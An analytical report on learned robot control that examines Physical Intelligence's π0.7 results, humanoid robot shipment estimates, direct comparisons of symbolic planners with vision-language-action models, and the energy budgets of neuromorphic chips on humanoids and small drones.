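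Whether more data makes a better robot can depend on the notes. Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then took the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and the full set. On each, they trained one model with the notes and one without, all from scratch. Performance kept rising with more data when the notes were included, even as the average recording got worse, but without them extra data could make the robot worse at folding. A company's total hours of recordings are therefore a poor guide to how good its robot will be. People also still have to write some of the notes.

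π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, such as making a double espresso, folding laundry and assembling a cardboard box. Physical Intelligence had earlier trained a specialist model for each of these jobs by trial and error. The general model performed about as well as the specialists, and was faster at assembling boxes and folding more varied laundry. But its training data included recordings of the specialists at work, and it did worse when the researchers left out all recordings of robots working on their own. No specialist would exist for a customer's unusual chore, so the model could not learn from one.

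Many of the other scores are for "task progress", which gives points for partial work. Replacing a kitchen bin bag is worth 12 points, three each for getting the bin out from under the sink, removing the old bag, fitting the new one and putting the bin back. A robot that didn't put the bin back could still score 75%, though a householder would count that run as a failure. Measuring progress is useful to researchers because it shows where a policy gets stuck.

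### New rooms, new instructions and a new body

Success rates fall to between 60% and 80% on tasks the robot has never done before. Ai and colleagues give this range as a summary and don't report how many robot trials it is based on.

Some kinds of novelty are easier for the model than others. It followed instructions far better than its two predecessors when tested on 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data. It also handled odd phrasing better, such as a request for the object someone "would use to eat soup".

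In a harder test, the researchers told the robot to do the opposite of what it had practised. In its training data, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub. When instructed to reverse this, π0.7 did so much more often than the older models, which tended to repeat the trained behaviour. For a second reversal, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the robot needed the generated pictures as well as written instructions.

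The most impressive result is that π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, for which Physical Intelligence had no folding data. The company had recorded T-shirt folding mainly on small, light two-armed robots, and the UR5e arms are longer, heavier and harder to steer. On the small robots, people tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but π0.7 adapted the skill to the larger arms by bringing the gripper straight down from above, which suits their shape better.

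To compare this with human performance, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts with no warm-up.

| | Full success | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators, by remote control | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |

The company describes this as matching expert operators, which is fair as far as it goes. But the people were driving an awkward machine for the first time, and would probably have improved within an afternoon. Nobody compared the robot with a person folding a shirt by hand. The sample is also small. Even 24 successes in 30 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. (The human figure also contains a slip somewhere, because no whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%.)

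### The air-fryer test

The same model partly succeeded at using an air fryer, a task it had not been trained on. The robot could earn one point each for opening the fryer, picking up a sweet potato, putting it in the basket and closing the fryer. Setting the temperature or timer earned no points, so the test measured only whether the robot could load the fryer.

*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model, describes a test in which researchers first gave a robot a single instruction, "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job.

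The robot did much better when a person then talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The same coaching helped it tip eight fake chips out of the fryer onto a plate, and toast half a bagel, a job with seven scored steps that include turning a knob and fetching a plate from an overhead cupboard. Earlier models did very badly under coaching because they couldn't follow the instructions closely enough.

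Finally, the researchers used the coach's words to train a second network to write the next instruction based on the scene and the steps so far. This network then replaced the coach. Across five new tasks, including the air fryer, the robot did roughly as well alone as it had with a live coach. Nobody had to record any new arm movements, which matters commercially because talking to a robot is far cheaper than steering one by remote control for hours.

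Physical Intelligence searched the training data at length to see how new the task was. It found two recordings from a home in which a robot pushed an air fryer's basket shut, and some data from a public collection made with a different arm. Videos of people and outside datasets also contained similar appliances. Ai and colleagues accept that with so much training data they can't be sure which tasks are truly unseen, but they argue that generalisation means recombining familiar pieces.

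This is good enough for a buyer who only needs the air fryer loaded, but it is less useful for forecasting. If a robot can manage a new chore only when its training data already contain most of the pieces, its range will grow with the variety of the recordings, and it won't manage chores unlike any in the data until someone records similar ones.

How the team worded the task mattered a great deal. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes Shi, one of the researchers, on an early air-fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. The rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task. Shi said the team was responsible for such failures.

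The robot could evidently already make the movements it needed, but the first wording didn't trigger them. An engineer can fix that easily, but someone at home would see a machine that fails 19 times in 20 and wouldn't know which words to change. The 95% also slightly overstates the robot's ability, because rewording an instruction until the score rises fits the instruction to the test. On the next chore, the robot may start at 5% again.

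### Scores from outside the company

A shared public test avoids some of these problems because every model faces the same tasks. Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 scored 20.5% on one such benchmark, MolmoSpaces, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Robotics & physical AI*. The figure comes from Multiverse Computing, which has made a version of π0.5 that is 60% smaller and scored 30.8%. Multiverse stands to gain from the comparison, but both scores are low.

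The 20.5% score and the 60% to 80% that Ai and colleagues report for new tasks come from different tasks and from models two generations apart, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much a maker exaggerates. It does show how much a score depends on who sets the test. Physical Intelligence can choose chores near the limit of what its model can do, where progress is visible, while people designing a general benchmark have no reason to. The smaller model's better score also suggests that something other than size limited π0.5 on this test.

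Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reported in December that Amazon's new robotics model, FAR-1, beat several general and specialised models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on certain visual tasks. Amazon's own teams ran the evaluations. Good vision should help a robot, but visual benchmarks don't measure how reliably it handles objects.

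### Who is buying humanoids

The research firm Counterpoint estimates that makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Two Chinese companies shipped most of them. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) lists about 9,700 from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree, followed by over 1,100 from Galbot, about 1,000 from UBTech and 650 from Leju.

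Shipments have since sped up. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, for a total of over 38,000 in nine months, according to 第一财经's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026). In August, the firm expected the year's total to pass 50,000, according to 第一财经's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). Makers can now reach 50,000 even if they ship about a quarter fewer robots in the fourth quarter than in the third.

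These totals are rough, though all are in the tens of thousands. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares Counterpoint's figure for the first half with Smart Analytics Global's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that IDC counted more than 19,000 from China, or 77.9% of the world total, which implies roughly 24,400 worldwide. The counts may differ partly because the sources define humanoids differently. Counterpoint, for example, includes Galbot, whose S1 has two arms on a wheeled base.

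Counterpoint's breakdown by use is more revealing than the total. The numbers of machines below apply its percentages to 22,000 shipments.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, education, research and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and helping shoppers | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

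Fewer than one in five went to the factories and warehouses that humanoid makers usually describe as their first real market. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows, and Unitree's G1 sells mostly to researchers and teachers. Performing on stage is paid work, in a sense, but it depends on balance and a rehearsed routine, so a robot that does it well provides little evidence about whether learned policies can handle unfamiliar objects.

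The Economist estimates that data-collection centres may have taken up to 13,000 Chinese humanoids in the same six months. That is hard to reconcile with this table, because it would account for nearly the whole first row and leave almost nothing for entertainment, schools and universities. The true number is probably well below 13,000, unless the industry alliance's much higher count of shipments is right. The categories also overlap. Counterpoint describes shops, including pharmacies with no human staff, as an important source of training data, so a robot may be collecting data while it fetches medicine.

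Growth in the third quarter came mostly from robots that deal with the public in places such as theme parks and shops. Industrial robots are increasing too, though from a low base. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S series to 5,000 robots, up from 2,000 to 3,000. It had delivered about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds by June, so it would need to ship about 4,000 in the second half of the year to meet the target.

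### Robots at paid work

To know whether a robot shipped to a factory does useful work unaided, a buyer would need its hours of operation, its output and the number of times a person had to step in. Companies more often announce milestones. AgiBot has groups of its G2 robots on production lines that make consumer electronics and car parts. Galbot announced in March that its S1 had passed acceptance at the battery maker CATL. Passing acceptance means the customer was satisfied with the machine, which is stronger evidence than a video, but it doesn't show how often a person has to step in during routine work.

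One of Physical Intelligence's partners, which uses the company's models to pack orders at customers' sites, comes closer to providing such a record. The partner's account, published by Physical Intelligence, plots success on a scale from 85% to 100% and packing speed on a scale from 125 to 175 items an hour. Both improved noticeably with π0.6, the generation before π0.7. The partner also says π0.6 reduced fatigue for its "remote intervention team". So these robots work for real customers at a useful pace, with people on call to help.

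Numbers at this end of the market are small. Robot.com, which began with delivery robots on university campuses, had placed nearly 40 of its wheeled R-noid humanoids with about a dozen customers by June, according to 凤凰网's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). One of them loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York and helps the staff pack orders. Robot.com expects customers to save on labour eventually, but says that for now it aims to introduce companies to robots and make their employees' work more pleasant. This emphasis suggests that the company is probably not confident that the robots already pay for themselves.

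A newly announced robot may not stay in use, even at Amazon, which has more experience with working robots than almost anyone. In October 2025 the company unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms to handle packages. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) described it as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. According to an update added to the same page four months later, dated 25 February 2026, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but is keeping the underlying technology.

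Physical Intelligence has developed some of the best-documented learned policies in the field, but it had no revenue in late October, when it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. "Real-world robotic applications are not easy," the company said. The lack of revenue may also reflect a choice to do research first, and a company can have an excellent model before it has a business.

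### Generality, reliability and speed

Learned robots have made their clearest progress in generality. π0.7 can work in rooms it has never seen and carry some skills to a new body, and Ai and colleagues have evidence that this ability comes more from the variety of the training data than from its volume. They retrained the model without the 20% of robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and its performance on short new chores, such as pressing the plunger of a coffee pot or wiping a pair of headphones, fell substantially. Removing a random 20% did much less harm. This is encouraging for companies that can record many different chores, but less so for a data centre where hundreds of robots repeat the same few.

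But customers still have to train even the models that have proved general in the laboratory. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced that outside developers could use its latest models over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers upload their own data to adapt a model to their robot and task. They would have little need for this service if a buyer could unpack a robot and simply tell it what to do. The company says adapting a model takes less data than it used to.

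How reliable a robot has to be depends on who can help when it fails. Suppose a packing robot handles 150 items an hour and gets 5% of them wrong, leaving a remote worker seven or eight problems an hour to fix. If each takes a minute, one person could look after up to eight robots, and the business might well make money. If the robots got 99% of items right, the same person could look after 40. In a home with no remote worker, a robot that was right 95% of the time would leave its mistakes for the owner to find. One that succeeds at 70% of unfamiliar chores, the middle of π0.7's range, would leave three in ten unfinished or done badly. This is one reason to expect learned policies to pay for themselves in warehouses well before they do in homes, even with identical software.

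There is much less evidence on speed. Ai and colleagues compare π0.7's pace with that of the company's older models, and in the shirt-folding comparison they told the human operators to aim for success. A sample prompt in the paper gives the robot 8,000 time steps to peel vegetables, or two minutes and 40 seconds at the usual 50 steps a second. The new kitchen chores took up to five minutes. In the October announcement, the video of one partner's robot plays at double speed. Computing accounts for little of the time these tasks take, since the model needs at most 127 milliseconds to work out its next block of movements, though that is on a data-centre graphics card.

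Slowness matters less if a robot can work long hours. A robot that packs 150 items an hour would pack 3,000 in 20 hours, and a person working twice as fast would need a ten-hour shift to match it. This assumes the robot runs for 20 hours a day with few interruptions, which a buyer can't check from a success rate or a shipment figure.

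## Whether symbolic planning makes robots better: the direct comparisons

π0.7 managed unfamiliar kitchen jobs far better when a person talked it through each step, so a learned robot can evidently gain from better instructions about what to do next. Advocates of symbols want a planner to supply those instructions. In 2026 several teams tested the idea by giving the same tasks to systems with and without symbols. The symbolic systems usually scored higher, but many of them also had better vision, different training or easier movements to make, and any of these can raise a score without help from the planning.

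### Towers of Hanoi with blocks

Gary Marcus's main evidence for neurosymbolic robots is the February experiment from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory. Duggan and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. They used blocks instead of discs and flat areas instead of pegs, so that the arm wouldn't fail just because a disc was hard to thread onto a peg.

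The comparison covered three systems. The first was the π0 VLA, given the single instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". The second was another copy of π0, given one short instruction at a time from a perfect plan, such as "Pick the red block". The third combined a symbolic planner with small learned skills, using the method of Lorang and colleagues. Both copies of π0 were trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. The neurosymbolic system was trained on 50 demonstrations of moving a single block, with no complete games. None of the systems was trained on the four-block game.

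| | π0, one instruction for the whole game | π0, following a perfect plan | Planner with learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves completed | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three-block games won | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block games won | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 megajoules | 64.9 megajoules | 0.85 megajoules |
| Energy per three-block game | 7.96 kilojoules | 6.94 kilojoules | 0.83 kilojoules |

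The eighty-fold gap in training energy comes mostly from time. Fine-tuning π0 took about 40 hours on one graphics card, and training the neurosymbolic system took 34 minutes. But 68.5 megajoules is only 19 kilowatt-hours, a few dollars' worth of electricity, and a company pays it once for each new task. (It would be much more if it included π0's original training.)

The gap during play matters more because it recurs with every game. π0 needed a graphics card and drew about 115 watts in total, while the neurosymbolic system ran on an ordinary processor and drew 19. If the energy used in lost games is included, π0 used about 23 kilojoules for each three-block game it won and the neurosymbolic system used about 0.9, a ratio of 27 to 1. These figures cover only computing, and a real arm's motors would add to both totals and probably make the ratio smaller.

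### How much of the gap comes from planning

A three-block game takes at least seven moves and a four-block game at least 15. If every move is equally risky and one failure ends the game, π0, which succeeded on 87% of single moves, should win 0.87⁷, or 38%, of three-block games. The neurosymbolic system, which succeeded on 99%, should win 0.99⁷, or 93%. They actually won 34% and 95%. So the 12-percentage-point difference on single moves is enough to produce nearly the whole three-block gap, even if both systems always planned the right next move.

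Duggan and colleagues also blame execution for most of π0's failures. π0 often tried again after a missed grasp but kept missing. The moves were not equally risky, though, so the calculation should not fit as well as it does. Many games ended within the first two moves, and π0 usually finished those that got further.

For the four-block game, the same calculation predicts that π0 should win 0.87¹⁵, or 12%, of its games, which is about six in 50. It won none, and the odds of that happening by luck are roughly 1 in 700. Duggan and colleagues observed that π0 seemed to be repeating the routine for three blocks. The first block goes to the right-hand area in the three-block game but to the middle in the four-block game, and π0 took it to the right anyway. This is a failure of planning. A symbolic planner avoids it by working out a new sequence for each starting position, and the neurosymbolic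 system won 78% of its games, not far below the 86% its single-move rate predicts.

π0 still failed when it was given a correct plan. The copy that received step-by-step instructions also carried the first block to the right, and the block landed in the middle only when the gripper dropped it on the way. Its 0% success rate on three blocks is unsurprising, because at 59.6% success per move it would be expected to complete all seven moves less than 3% of the time. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the variety of instructions made this copy's movements less precise, while the other copy had partly memorised the game.

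A planner is useful only if the skills it calls on do what the plan requires. π0 was a 2024 model, and Physical Intelligence's models before π0.7 were poor at following step-by-step coaching. The result may therefore reflect π0's limits more than what a planner could do with a newer VLA.

Other features of the experiment helped the neurosymbolic system. The puzzle has a few exact rules, and the cameras can see every block. A separate detector turned the images into block positions, and people labelled the states in the demonstrations. π0's fine-tuning software also had a questionable default setting, which converted absolute positions into relative movements even though the team's data were already relative. Duggan and colleagues kept the default to match the published code, and they say switching it off didn't change the overall pattern.

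They also asked three vision-language models to plan the game from the rules and photographs of the start and the goal. GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest, taking about a minute each time. Two small models, with three and seven billion parameters, never produced a valid plan. The team concluded that such models are not reliable planners. However, GPT-5 came out in 2025, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro rivalled conventional planners in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

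### Search without written symbols

In October, *Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer π0.5 on a four-disc version of the puzzle with a real robot arm. Even after training on complete solutions, π0.5 got only 23% of the way through the 15-move puzzle on average, although it passed every test of a single move. If a failed move ends the attempt, that average implies a success rate of about 78% per move. Moves must therefore be harder in a long sequence than on their own, perhaps because each one leaves the discs or the arm slightly out of place.

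Another learned model, Cosmos Policy, reached 76% with the same training, so not every learned policy breaks down this quickly. But when the team trained both models only on pieces of the puzzle up to five moves long, π0.5 fell to 3% and Cosmos Policy to 5%, which means they rarely joined familiar pieces into a longer solution.

Xu and colleagues built a system that could, reaching 99.6% progress with the complete solutions and 100% without them. It searches for a plan without hand-written predicates or operators. A pretrained network turns each camera image into a list of numbers. The software picks a limited set of training images as landmarks, choosing ones the arm's learned controller can reliably reach. A second network learns which landmarks can follow which. The search then finds the shortest chain of landmarks from the current image to a photograph of the goal, and the controller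 moves the arm from one to the next, using the camera to correct small errors. Planning about five minutes of movement takes less than a second.

The choice of landmarks matters a good deal. In a simulated version of the puzzle, the success rate peaked at about 90% when the software chose landmarks the controller could reach, and at 40% when it grouped images with similar numbers.

Symbolic planners usually both search ahead and describe the world in terms a person can read. In this experiment, searching ahead was enough to solve the puzzle, although an engineer can't inspect one of the landmarks and read "small disc on middle peg". The team still used a symbolic planner to generate the legal moves in the training data.

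### Ordinary objects on a table

Planners have an advantage on puzzles, so a test with snacks, toys and bottles is more informative. Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP, their task and motion planner, with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations from the same type of robot setup. Each system made 165 attempts across 28 scenes, some real and some simulated.

| Kind of task | TiPToP | π0.5 |
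|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Picking the right object out of clutter | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instructions that need interpreting, such as "largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Planning doesn't explain all of TiPToP's advantage. In the two middle rows, the vision-language model that writes its goals also helped. Better understanding of the instruction could account for most of the advantage there, and a VLA built on a stronger vision-language model might close that gap without a planner.

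The last row is the best evidence for planning, since it includes packing a tray and moving an obstacle out of the way. But TiPToP's designers ran most of the real trials in that row. A second team, at the University of Pennsylvania and including several of the paper's authors, independently ran 15 of the real scenes. TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 attempts and π0.5 in 27. Only one of those scenes, putting AirPods in a cup, had several steps, and π0.5 succeeded at it three times to TiPToP's one.

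TiPToP also failed at a simulated task because it had trouble with the shape of bananas. It never put a banana in a bin, while π0.5 did so nine times out of ten.

TiPToP also averaged 46.1% on nine picking and placing tasks from the MolmoSpaces benchmark, against 13.6% for π0.5. A VLA trained on data from the benchmark's own simulators did better than both, averaging 60.1%, though TiPToP scored higher than it at putting one object next to another (38.0% against 28.7%). On most of these tasks, a developer with plenty of data from the same setting would have done better to train a network than to use the planner.

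### Telling a VLA which step it is on

Other researchers have added symbols to a VLA and tested it on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, and the hardest group, LIBERO-Long, includes "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it". *NS-VLA* breaks this instruction into picking up the bowl, placing it and closing the drawer. It moves on from a pickup only when a learned classifier labels the step complete and the gripper's sensors show that it is holding something.

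No LIBERO-Long task has more than four such steps, and the instruction usually gives their order. The benchmark therefore tests whether a robot can keep track of a short sequence, and hardly tests planning.

With only five demonstrations per task, the symbolic version scored 42.0% on LIBERO-Long, while the VLA it was built on averaged 29.3%. The VLA's scores also varied much more across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.6 percentage points compared with 9.6 for the symbolic version. The symbolic version's more dependable training may be a bigger benefit than its higher average.

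The paper's tests of individual parts make the benefit of symbols less clear. Switching off the step tracking while the robot worked lowered performance by only 2.6 points. Leaving out a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the robot practised and learned from its successes, lowered it by 12.4 points.

On a real arm, the symbolic version succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the original VLA in 40. The gain was 20 percentage points in each of the three categories, including tasks that only required picking something up. The gain on the pick-up tasks is odd, because the paper proves that its method is identical to the original VLA when a plan has just one step. Something else must have contributed, such as extra practice, skills shared between tasks, or a lucky training run.

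### The same gains from practice alone

The strongest evidence against the need for symbols comes from *Price the Action Chunks* (Zou, Lu and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers started with a VLA that had seen one demonstration of each LIBERO task and succeeded on 17.3% of attempts at the long tasks. After reinforcement learning in simulation, it succeeded on 97.6%, without a written plan, step names or symbolic rules.

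In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the software's only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded. If a robot grasps a bowl well, carries it to the drawer and drops it, the failure counts against the grasp as well as the drop. Zou and colleagues compare attempts that pass through similar situations. If 30% of attempts succeed from the point where the gripper reaches the bowl, and 70% from the point where it holds the bowl securely, the movements between those points get credit for the 40-point improvement, even in an attempt that fails later. The software ignores differences small enough to be noise.

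Four other reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison also worked without a symbolic planner, scoring between 91.7% and 98.6% on the same tasks.

*NS-VLA* had found the opposite, that reinforcement learning without its symbolic structure produced no successes in 640 attempts. The results probably differ because the robots started with different success rates. A robot can't learn from its successes if it has none, and in that paper's tests the VLA scored 0% when the researchers removed the step instructions. Zou and colleagues' robot was already succeeding about one time in six, and it had far more practice, with 512 attempts in each batch. Symbols may therefore help most at the start of training, when a robot would otherwise rarely succeed, and matter less once it can practise on its own.

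The 97.6% result depends on resetting the scene thousands of times and scoring every attempt correctly, which a simulator can do. The robot also practised the same tasks it was tested on. The test didn't require it to combine steps in a new order, which π0 failed to do with four blocks.

The method improved real robots less, raising π0.5's average from 41.25% to 61.25% with 60 recorded attempts per task. The two tasks were putting a remote control in a box and sorting a fruit and a vegetable into trays. The symbolic version of the VLA also gained 20 points on its arm. The robots, tasks and starting models were different, so we can't rank the two methods from these figures, but a robot maker can evidently get a gain of this size without symbols.

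### Planning without a body

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used two simulated homes, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, to measure planning separately from dexterity. An agent in these simulators chooses actions such as "open the fridge", and the simulator carries them out with no risk of a missed grasp.

The agent works in two stages. A vision-language model first explores the home and records the facts the task needs, such as which cupboard holds the apple. The agent then plans from those facts. A symbolic program blocks any action whose preconditions don't hold, and a search compares where the remaining actions lead. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the agent completed 94.5% of VirtualHome tasks and 90.3% of ALFWorld tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model choosing one action at a time from the images completed 62.5% and 26.9%. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger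 commercial model, completed 91.0% and 50.8% when choosing actions the same way.

The team also removed the rules and the search separately, using the 27-billion-parameter model and the same recorded facts each time.

| | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rules nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Rules only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Either the rules or looking ahead was enough in VirtualHome, where successful plans had at most eight actions. ALFWorld plans could run to 30 actions, and some tasks required the agent to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. The agent needed both there, because the rules prevented impossible actions but not the many possible ones that didn't help it reach the goal. This comparison is the clearest evidence that symbolic planning itself improves results, because everything else stayed the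 same.

The agent had advantages a real robot would lack. Albinhassan and colleagues supplied all the operators in advance and took the planning goals from the benchmarks' own symbolic descriptions. Most of the remaining failures came from vision, for example when the model overlooked a fork that blended into a tabletop. The baselines don't include a conventional planner working from the same facts. Such a planner might have done as well as the language model.

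*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from the Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, proposes a graph of tasks that records which steps depend on which, with a VLA carrying out each step. Its 75 trials with surgical instruments did not test whether symbolic planning helps. In those trials, a real robot succeeded 25 times out of 25 when a magenta ring on the camera image marked where to look, and 20 out of 25 when the same model worked without the ring.

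In all five failures, the robot put an instrument in the wrong container. The instruction told it to use the "highlighted" container, but without the ring nothing was highlighted. It chose correctly five times out of ten, the rate expected from guessing between two containers. A third version, trained to attend to the right place and given "left" or "right" in words, also scored 25 out of 25. Chavan and colleagues say they have not yet tested the full system, including whether the graph keeps the steps in a valid order.

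### Which tasks gain from symbols

How much a planner can help depends on how reliable the robot's skills are. If each move succeeds 87% of the time and the robot can't recover from mistakes, it wins only 12% of 15-move games even with a perfect planner. At 95% per move, it wins 46%. A robot maker whose machine often drops things should therefore improve its grasping before adding a planner. Planning adds little on short chores, where π0.5 was slightly ahead of TiPToP.

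Symbolic planning helps most when a robot has to work out an order of steps it wasn't trained on, and when a wrong order is hard to undo. Examples include packing a full box, assembling parts that block access to one another, and cooking food before serving it. Clearing bowls from a table needs less planning because almost any order works. A factory robot that repeats the same ten steps can learn the sequence through practice, although its owner might still want rules that people can read and inspect.

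A planner is more useful in homes because the objects and requests keep changing. But its facts are also harder to keep correct there, since a person may move an apple after the robot has recorded where it is. TiPToP plans from a single look, so it would keep reaching for the old location. A household planner would need to keep checking its facts and replanning, and the learned skills below it would need to follow each new instruction more faithfully than π0 did.

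## Whether the chip's energy use and speed limit a robot

The planner that beat π0 at the Towers of Hanoi also used much less energy for computing, but on a real arm the saving would have been a smaller share of the total because the motors use energy too. Likewise, an efficient neuromorphic chip can save only the battery energy that goes to computing, and a fast one can speed up a robot's reactions only if computing causes much of the delay.

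If computing uses a fraction *c* of a robot's total power, a chip that used no electricity would lengthen the running time by *c*/(1 − *c*). The gain is about 5% when computing uses 5% of the power, and the running time doubles when it uses half.

### Power budgets for a humanoid and a 27-gram drone

Figure's specification for the battery in its third humanoid gives 2.3 kilowatt-hours and five hours of running time, an average of 460 watts. NVIDIA rates its Jetson Thor robot computer at 40 to 130 watts. If the humanoid's computer uses 100 watts, the motors, sensors and everything else use 360, and a computer that used no power would extend the running time by almost an hour and a half.

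The gain depends heavily on the size of the model. The table keeps the other 360 watts fixed and varies only the power used for computing. The last row is for a hypothetical humanoid carrying the four H200 cards that Yu and colleagues needed for their largest model, with each card drawing NVIDIA's maximum rating of 700 watts.

| What the humanoid computes | Assumed power | Running time | Gain if computing were free |
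|---|---|---|---|
| A small balance controller | 1 W | 6 h 22 min | 1 min |
| A VLA on a robot computer | 100 W | 5 h | 1 h 23 min |
| A 552-billion-parameter model on four data-centre cards | 2,800 W | 44 min | 5 h 40 min |

Computing noticeably drains a humanoid's battery only when the model is large, and existing neuromorphic chips can hold only small models. Moving the balance controller to a neuromorphic chip would add about a minute to the robot's running time.

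The Crazyflie 2.1, a very small research drone from the Swedish company Bitcraze, weighs 27 grams. Its battery holds about 0.93 watt-hours and keeps it in the air for seven minutes, so it uses about 7.9 watts, mostly to stay up. The next table adds three computers to that load, ignoring their weight for now.

| Added computer | Power | Flight time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Navion, a conventional chip that tracks a drone's own motion | 0.002 W | 0.1 s |
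| Two first-generation Loihi chips, idle | 0.14 W | 7 s |
| NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small robot computer, under load | 3 W | Nearly 2 min |

The Navion figure comes from the reference list of *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of very small drones. The Loihi figure is based on an idle power of 0.07 watts per chip, taken from *SpikeBill* (2026), a program for estimating what large spiking networks cost to run. A neuromorphic chip would clearly use less power than the Jetson, but a conventional chip built for one job uses less than either.

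For a drone this small, a chip's weight matters more than the electricity it uses, so a low-power chip that needs a heavy circuit board is a bad choice. In theory, the power a drone needs to hover rises with its weight to the power of 1.5, if its propellers stay the same. Five extra grams would therefore raise the Crazyflie's power use by about 29%, or 2.3 watts, and shorten its flight by more than a minute and a half.

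The chip's energy use and speed are less limiting for drones of around a kilogram. If one needs 150 watts to hover, replacing its 3-watt computer with one that used no power would lengthen its flight by 2%.

### What the reported savings compare

Papers on neuromorphic robots often report savings by a factor of ten, a hundred or several thousand. Many applications also need a conventional processor, so *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, recommends judging neuromorphic chips as part of a complete system, which few robot experiments do.

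Researchers at Delft University of Technology have produced some of the best-known results in flight. *Neuromorphic control for optic-flow-based landings of MAVs using the Loihi processor* (2020), by Dupeyroux, Hagenaars and colleagues, describes landing a small drone with a network of just 35 neurons. A later Delft drone, which weighed a kilogram, also handled vision on the Loihi chip. *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2023, published in Science Robotics in 2024) describes how it used an event camera pointing down at a flat floor. Four copies of a spiking network, with about 28,800 neurons and two million connections in total, each estimated the floor's apparent motion in one corner of the image. They updated the drone's thrust and tilt commands about 200 times a second, and a conventional autopilot carried out the commands.

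During fast motion, each update took 27 microjoules on Loihi and about 76,500 on a Jetson Nano, roughly 2,800 times as much. But these figures include only the energy each board used above its idle level, and the Loihi board drew 0.938 watts while idle and 0.946 while working. With idle power included, each update took about 3.5 millijoules on Loihi and about 120 on the Jetson, 35 times as much.

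The Jetson was also the wrong comparison, because it had to simulate spikes, which graphics processors do badly. The Delft paper acknowledges that an ordinary network would have run more efficiently on the Jetson. An ordinary network was also more accurate, and the version adapted for Loihi had 50% more error than the best version. The energy test used data already in memory, so it left out the energy used by the camera and by the small computer that passed the camera's signals to Loihi.

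Jiang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in October 2026 by running a non-spiking network on the ordinary chips. Their drone's navigation network used 3.7 times as much energy per decision on a Jetson Orin NX in its 10-watt mode as the spiking version used on Loihi. On an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, it used 25.5 times as much. The choice of ordinary chip alone changed the result almost sevenfold. These figures leave out idle power and the drone's vision networks.

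Delft researchers have since worked on neuromorphic control of a drone's tilt, a faster layer that the earlier drone left to its autopilot.

### Small networks and oversized rivals

Stewart and colleagues, whose space station robot was described earlier, compared Loihi 2 with a Quadro RTX 8000, a workstation graphics card. Each decision took 13 millijoules on the Loihi 2 board and 217 on the card, about 17 times as much. The paper's figure of 20 times combines energy with delay. The team used this card because its robot simulator needs one.

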